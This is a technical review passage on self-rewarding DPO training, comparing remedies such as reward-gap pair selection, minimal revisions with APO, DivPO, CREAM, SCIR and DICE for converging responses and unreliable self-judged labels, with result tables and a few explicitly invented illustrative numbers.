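Anchored rejection takes a worse response from a source other than the current model. Other researchers kept the current model's responses but changed which two form a pair, how the model scores them, or what else it trains on. They mainly measured benchmark scores or the variety of outputs, not how similar chosen and rejected responses become over rounds. Their results are therefore more useful for deciding what to do about converging responses than for determining whether responses converge.

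### How far apart the two responses should be

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, directly varied the gap in reward between the chosen and rejected responses. They drew 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a separate reward model, and marked seven positions among the scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean (μ), and the points one and two standard deviations (σ) above and below the mean. Pairing these positions in every possible way gave 21 datasets. They trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each dataset, using one round of DPO.

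Pairs with a wide gap generally worked better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% when the chosen response came from μ + 2σ and the rejected one from μ − 2σ, but only 34.63% when the rejected response came from μ + σ instead. Training on even those close pairs helped, since Wu and colleagues had measured the untrained model at 22.9%.

The difference of 13.5 points may overstate the harm done when chosen and rejected responses are close. If scores follow a bell curve, a response at μ + σ is better than about 84% of the model's answers, so rejecting it trains the model away from good answers. In a self-rewarding loop that has converged, the rejected response is still among the model's worst answers, but those are not much worse than its best.

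Pairing the highest-scored of 200 answers with the lowest gave the widest gap in score, but a win rate about three points below 48.18%. This rule tended to do worse as the number of samples grew. It also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues took as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may fail in some obvious way, such as breaking off halfway, and a model can learn to avoid that without learning what separates a good answer from an ordinary one.

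Plain self-rewarding loops are far below this limit. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 200 answers are about 5.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.7 for the best and worst of seven. Anchored rejection could exceed the limit. In the invented example of that method, the initial model's answer with a score of 2.3 was about six standard deviations below the current model's average.

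Theory gives a reason for close pairs to teach less on average. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out how one small training step changes a response's DPO reward *f*, which is β times the log ratio in the DPO loss:

$$\Delta f(y) \approx 2\alpha\,p(y)\,\big(W(y)-W_\theta(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\theta f(y)\|^2$$

Here α is the step size and *p*(*y*) is how often response *y* appears in the data. *W*(*y*) is its true chance of beating the responses it faces, and *W_θ*(*y*) is the chance that the model's rewards imply. At the start of a round, all the rewards are zero, so *W_θ* is 0.5 and only responses that win more than half the time become more likely.

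In this analysis, labels are drawn at random, and the better response wins more often as its lead in quality grows. A lead of 1 gives it a 73% chance of winning, 23 points above even. A lead one-ninth as large gives it a 52.8% chance, 2.8 points above even. A ninefold smaller lead therefore weakens the average push about eightfold, because opposing labels cancel. In a self-rewarding loop the judge supplies the labels, so how much they cancel depends on how reliably the judge ranks close answers.

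The formula treats each response separately, so it leaves out gradient entanglement. When Kim and colleagues trained a model for one step on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. When the data contained many pairs, many chosen responses became less likely, which is called likelihood displacement.

### Close pairs that train well

Some close pairs make very good training data. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write an answer and GPT-4 Turbo revise it, changing as little as possible. The revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. They compared these pairs with three other datasets built on the same 32,000 prompts. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The second used answers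 that other models had written and a judge had already compared. In the third, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch.

They also tested new losses, which they call *anchored preference optimization* (the name has nothing to do with anchored rejection). DPO controls only the difference between the two rewards, whereas APO-zero, one of the new losses, has a separate term for each response:

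$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(f(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(f(y_l)\big)$$

The APO-zero version of Anchored Preference Optimization raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more. It suits data whose chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes.

The table gives the largest gain on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, over 18 passes through the data. Each cell has results for two editions of the test. Text overlap is the share of tokens common to both responses.

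| Source of the pairs | Text overlap | DPO | Best loss tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision by GPT-4 Turbo | 43% | +0.55, +5.05 | APO-zero: +7.65, +5.95 |
| Two answers by the model itself | 39% | +4.00, +5.20 | APO-zero: +4.65, +5.35 |
| Answers by other models | 18% | +1.10, +4.30 | APO-down: +2.70, +4.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo from scratch against the model | 24% | −5.00, −3.10 | fine-tuning on chosen responses: +2.45, +5.05 |

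The first and last rows make the most informative comparison, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both. Under DPO, the revisions helped a little and the fresh answers lowered scores. On the newer edition, APO-zero gained 5.95 points with the revisions and lost 4.85 with the fresh answers. A good chosen response was therefore not enough, because the pair also had to isolate what made it good.

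Revisions have less of an advantage over the model's own pairs. With DPO, the loss that most self-rewarding loops use, revisions did no better than pairs of the model's own answers. The overlap was also nearly as high in the model's own pairs, so revision made the texts only slightly more alike. On AlpacaEval, the best length-controlled gain came from the model's own pairs (7.63 points, against 5.08 for the revisions with APO-zero). The figures in the table are also inflated for every method, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its score on the same test.

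### Relevant differences and incidental ones

These results are consistent if a small difference between responses helps training when it concerns quality and hurts when it is noise. A reviser changes an answer to improve it, so much of the difference between the two versions concerns quality. Two samples from a model late in self-rewarding training may differ just as little, but in wording or in some quirk that affected the judge's score.

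Noise in the pairs can be random or systematic. Random differences, such as the choice of example, favour the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so they mostly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of the number of pairs. Habits such as extra length can favour the chosen response repeatedly, so their total grows as fast as the total difference in quality. The table shows totals over 4,000 pairs, using invented numbers for the average differences in quality and habit and for the typical size of the random differences.

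| Pair | Quality, habit, random difference | Total quality | Total habit | Total random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful revision | 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 | 2,000 | 400 | 32 |
| Self-rewarding, early round | 0.5, 0.1, 2 | 2,000 | 400 | 126 |
| Self-rewarding, late round | 0.05, 0.1, 1 | 200 | 400 | 63 |
| Stronger model against the current one | 1, 2, 3 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 190 |

The model learns twice as much habit as quality from both late self-rewarding pairs and pairs with a stronger model, although the two kinds of pairs look very different. It learns five times as much quality as habit from revisions and early self-rewarding pairs. Wrong labels reduce the average difference in quality, so they move a loop toward the third row even if its answers still vary.

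Researchers could test this account by having a reliable outside judge check the order of each pair from a late self-rewarding round. They would then group the pairs by whether they are close or distant and whether the judge confirmed their order, and train a separate copy of the model on an equal number of pairs from each of the four groups. The copy trained on confirmed close pairs should do badly if closeness itself weakens training, and well if the problem is noise in the ordering.

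*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) does something similar for models that use software tools, building each pair around the step where two attempts at a task diverge. A filter drops a pair if the chosen attempt had already gone wrong before that step, or if the rejected action was correct. On retail tasks, DPO raised the share of runs with every action right from 41% to 46%. The filter relies on a benchmark's notes on which actions are correct, and a self-rewarding loop doesn't have these. Training was also fragile, and one of 16 configurations reduced the score on banking tasks to 0.01.

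Training on distant pairs can also fail, even when the labels are correct. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026), the chosen response was the right answer to a medical exam question and the rejected one was a wrong option picked at random. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DPO scored 8 points lower with Phi-3-mini and 14 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B, but 7 points higher with Llama-3.2-3B. The paper's explanation is that a model that already knows better learns little from a random wrong option, while a less knowledgeable model still benefits. Testing this would require a run with wrong options that are easy to confuse with the right one.

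### Choosing rare good answers

If a model's answers are growing alike, training could reward the unusual ones. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss but changed how they selected pairs. Their method, DivPO, puts the highest-scoring answers in one pool and the lowest-scoring answers in another. The most unusual answer in the top pool becomes the chosen response, and the most typical answer in the bottom pool becomes the rejected response. A parameter ρ sets the size of the pools, much as in Wu and colleagues' length rule. Researchers can measure how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, how common its words are, or another language model's judgment.

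In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job, in a fixed format. Outputs in the right format earned a reward of 1, and all others earned 0. DivPO therefore put all the valid outputs in both the chosen and rejected pools, so its main pairs contrasted rare details with common ones. Ordinary DPO used valid outputs as chosen responses and invalid ones as rejected. Some runs trained on a fixed set of samples, and others drew new samples from the current model at every step.

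Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 outputs from each model. For each of the three details, they divided the number of different values by the number of valid outputs, then averaged the three ratios. Like a distinct n-gram score, this average tends to fall as the set of outputs grows. The last column of the table partly corrects for this by multiplying the average by the number of valid outputs.

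| Model | Valid outputs | Different values per valid output | Different values, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.5% | 24.1% | about 1,100 |
| DPO, fixed samples | 99.3% | 20.4% | about 2,030 |
| DPO, new samples at every step | 100.0% | 8.5% | about 850 |
| DivPO, new samples at every step | 99.8% | 54.1% | about 5,400 |

With fixed samples, DPO lowered the ratio, but the model produced more different values than before, so its variety may not have fallen. With new samples at every step, the model did lose variety, producing fewer different values even though it had more than twice as many valid outputs. DivPO reversed this loss, and a separate reward model rated its outputs about as highly as those from DPO.

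The run with new samples is useful evidence about variety within a prompt, since it used only one prompt and kept training the model on its own answers. Variety collapsed even though the reward did not favour any name or city. This is some evidence against the idea that a judge's preferences cause most of the narrowing. However, valid outputs may have contained common names more often from the start, and training on a single prompt is an extreme case.

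In another test, models listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, but their reward model score was 6.4% lower. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote full stories from these lists, the gain in variety was smaller. Each set of sixteen stories for one title contained an average of 814 different words with DivPO's lists and 708 with DPO's.

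DivPO might help a self-rewarding loop by keeping the next round's answers varied. It also rejects answers that the model often writes, which should limit the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe. But the rule reduces the score gap between chosen and rejected answers, which may be only 40% of the range of scores when ρ is 30%. The rule may also choose a rare answer that a noisy judge overrated. Lanchantin and colleagues scored the story words with an outside reward model and drew 100 answers per prompt, so their results are weak evidence of how the rule would work with a self-judge and seven answers.

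### Checking the judge against the previous round

Another approach keeps close pairs in the data but trains on them less confidently. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), who are not the Temporal Self-Rewarding team, argued in *CREAM* that self-rewarding forces a model to pick a winner even when two answers are about equally good. Two reliable judges would often disagree about such a pair. A self-rewarding loop has only one judge, so they used the previous round's model as a second.

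They scored answers with the *implicit reward*, which is the log ratio from the DPO loss, because they found that models of about 7 billion parameters did poorly when prompted for scores. An answer gets a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely than it was under the initial model. The reward in the theory of Fu and colleagues is instead the log-probability alone. An answer whose probability has risen from 1% to 2% in training gets an implicit reward of log 2, or 0.69, while one that has stayed at 50% gets zero, even though the second is far more likely.

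In each round, the current and previous models both rank the same five answers to each prompt. Kendall's τ measures their agreement, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The consistency rate *C* is the average of (τ + 1)/2 over all prompts. The loss for a pair with margin *m* is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,C\log\sigma(m)-(1-C)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to the margin *m* is σ(*m*) − *C*. The margin is zero at the start of a round, so the loss pulls the two responses apart with a strength of *C* − 0.5, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the consistency rate *C* is 0.73, the pull starts at 0.23 and disappears once the margin reaches about 1, whereas ordinary DPO never quite stops pulling the responses apart. If *C* fell below 0.5, the loss would favour the response that the model ranked lowest.

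The table gives average accuracy on five tests with fixed answers, covering science, common sense and school maths. M1 is the model after supervised fine-tuning, so M2 has had one self-rewarding round. The plain loop also used the implicit reward.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, plain loop | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |
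| Llama-2, plain loop | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 | | | |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 | | | |

In these runs, self-rewarding training lowered Llama-3's score by more than 12 points between its first and fifth rounds, and Llama-2's by nine points in two rounds. CREAM prevented most of this loss and produced a modest gain, which longer answers alone cannot explain. Wang, He and colleagues did not measure how similar the responses were, so the drop could have come from the responses growing alike, from bad labels or from too much training.

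The plain loop's labels were unstable. After the first round, successive Llama-3 models agreed on both the best and the worst of five answers for only 3% of prompts, below the 5% expected from random rankings. CREAM's models agreed on 19% of prompts after the first round and 59% after the second. But rankings can agree without being accurate, and a method that changes the model less will also leave its rankings more stable. The models' ranking accuracy was no higher than 70%.

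CREAM's loss softens every pair equally, including those on which both models agree, because *C* is an average over all prompts. Contrary to what its motivation suggests, the benefit therefore cannot come from training less on the doubtful pairs in particular. Some of it probably comes from keeping margins small. A simpler penalty on large differences between the two responses' probability ratios achieved 41% of CREAM's advantage over the plain loop for Llama-3 at M3, and 77% for Llama-2.

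When Wang, He and colleagues measured consistency against a stronger outside reward model, the average at M2 rose from 48.83 to 50.16 for Llama-2, the weaker model, but hardly changed for Llama-3.

### Making two judgments agree

A model trained with DPO can judge an answer by its implicit reward or by answering a judging prompt. Zhou, Guo and colleagues found that the two judgments disagreed on about half of Mistral-7B's new pairs in the plain loop. Their method, *self-consistent internal rewards* (SCIR), trains the two judgments to agree and uses a pair for DPO only when they agree.

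The method picks two of the model's four answers at random. At every training step, the current model compares them by implicit reward and with two judging prompts, each showing the answers in both orders. A consistency loss pulls each judgment toward the other when the other is at least 70% confident. It also rewards confident predictions, so that the model cannot satisfy the loss by calling every pair a tie. The DPO loss applies only if both judgments pick the same winner. In later rounds, the method also penalises length.

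The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval over three rounds.

| Model and method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted judge | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% |
| Mistral-7B, implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% |
| Mistral-7B, outside reward model | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% |
| Mistral-7B, SCIR | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% |
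| Mistral-7B-Instruct, prompted judge | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SCIR | 22.06% | 28.81% | 34.83% | 35.02% |

With the prompted judge, both models gained in the first round and then lost most of the gain. Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters, and its uncorrected win rate kept rising, so that measure alone would not have shown the loss. SCIR did much better on both models, though it did not improve their scores on GSM8K or on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

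SCIR's results also suggest that a loop does not need the widest possible pairs. Two random answers are on average about half as far apart as the best and worst of four, so SCIR started from closer pairs than the plain loop, yet it outperformed that loop. SCIR changed many other things too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance, but the result is consistent with the view that a reliable label can matter more than a wide gap.

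How much can agreement between two judgments achieve? If they are right with probabilities *a* and *b* and make independent mistakes, the share of agreed labels that are right is

$$\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)}$$

If two independent judgments are each right 60% of the time, they agree on 52% of pairs, and the labels they agree on are right 69% of the time. If one judgment is right only half the time, the agreed labels are no more accurate than the other judgment alone, so filtering helps only if both are right more often than chance. Training the judgments to agree can also make them less independent, since both may learn to make the same mistakes. On RewardBench, however, the agreed labels were more accurate than either judgment alone, and for the Instruct model they became more accurate from round to round.

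Zhou, Guo and colleagues repeated the third round on Mistral-7B with one component removed each time. Removing the agreement filter lowered the win rate from 24.92% to 22.43%, and removing the consistency loss lowered it to 22.69%. Removing any one of the other components lowered it by 1 to 1.5 points. All of these runs started from the same model, already trained for two rounds with the full method, so they probably understate how much each component contributes over a full training run.

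### Implicit rewards with replayed data

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, also replaced the prompted judge with the implicit reward, in a method called DICE. They began with two models that had already had DPO training on UltraFeedback. Each round draws 16 answers per prompt and scores them by

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}-\alpha|y|$$

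where π_{*t*−1} is the current model, π_{*t*−2} is the one before it, and |*y*| is the answer's length in characters. The first term is high for answers that the last round of training made more likely, so each round tends to continue in the direction of the one before, including any mistakes. These scores almost never tie, which avoids one consequence of score saturation.

Without the length penalty, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues searched for the α that brought the average difference closest to zero. At α = 0.023, the chosen responses were on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones. Unlike the length correction of Park and colleagues, this penalty affects only which responses form a pair, not the DPO loss.

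The method then mixes the new pairs with pairs from UltraFeedback. For one model, an even split worked best. This mixing, called *experience replay*, is meant to stop the model from forgetting what it learned in its first DPO training. Chen, Liu and colleagues call the UltraFeedback pairs human preference data, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues list UltraFeedback among the datasets labelled by language models.

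Replay adds pairs whose contrast does not depend on the current model. The model has already trained on these pairs, but each round's new reference model resets their margins, so they can still help or harm training.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after each of two rounds.

| Method | Zephyr 7B | Llama-3-8B-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 12.69% | 18.20% |
| More DPO on UltraFeedback only | 13.40%, 4.96% | 20.22%, 21.04% |
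| Prompted self-judge | 15.36%, 14.14% | 20.30%, 21.80% |
| DICE | 19.03%, 20.71% | 25.08%, 27.55% |

DICE raised the two models' win rates by 8.02 and 9.35 points. After two rounds, it led the prompted self-judge by 6.6 and 5.8 points, which is the more relevant comparison for self-rewarding. Chen, Liu and colleagues suspected that the judge's whole-number scores from 0 to 5 were too coarse to separate good answers. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data.

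The length penalty accounts for most of the first-round gain. Zephyr's win rate was 13.32% without penalty or replay, 18.88% with the penalty alone, 15.92% with replay alone, and 19.03% with both. Without replay, doubling the penalty cut the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876 and lowered the win rate to 14.40%. Replay alone cannot replace new answers, since a second round on old pairs left Zephyr far worse than before.

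Chen, Liu and colleagues tuned β on AlpacaEval itself for every method, so the win rates on it are probably somewhat high. They also saw no further improvement after three rounds. DICE may therefore make the first rounds more productive without removing whatever makes self-rewarding training level off.

### What each remedy changes

The table sets the remedies side by side. A round means one in which the model trains on pairs that it labelled itself.

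| Remedy | What it changes | Failure it targets | What researchers measured | Self-rewarding rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting answers near μ − 2σ | which answers form a pair | gaps that are too narrow or too extreme | length-controlled win rate, training loss | none (outside reward model) |
| Minimal revisions with APO | who writes the chosen response, and the loss | irrelevant differences within a pair | accuracy, win rate, text overlap within pairs | none (GPT-4 Turbo revises) |
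| DivPO | which answers form a pair | loss of variety | variety of outputs, reward-model scores | none (rule or outside reward model) |
| CREAM | how confidently the model trains on its labels | unreliable labels for similar answers | accuracy, agreement between successive rounds | up to 5 |
| SCIR | how the model labels pairs, and which it keeps | conflict between a model's two judgments | win rate, judging accuracy, agreement between judgments | 3 |
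| DICE | the scoring, the length penalty and the data mix | coarse scores, longer answers, forgetting | win rate, answer length, agreement with GPT-4o | 2 |
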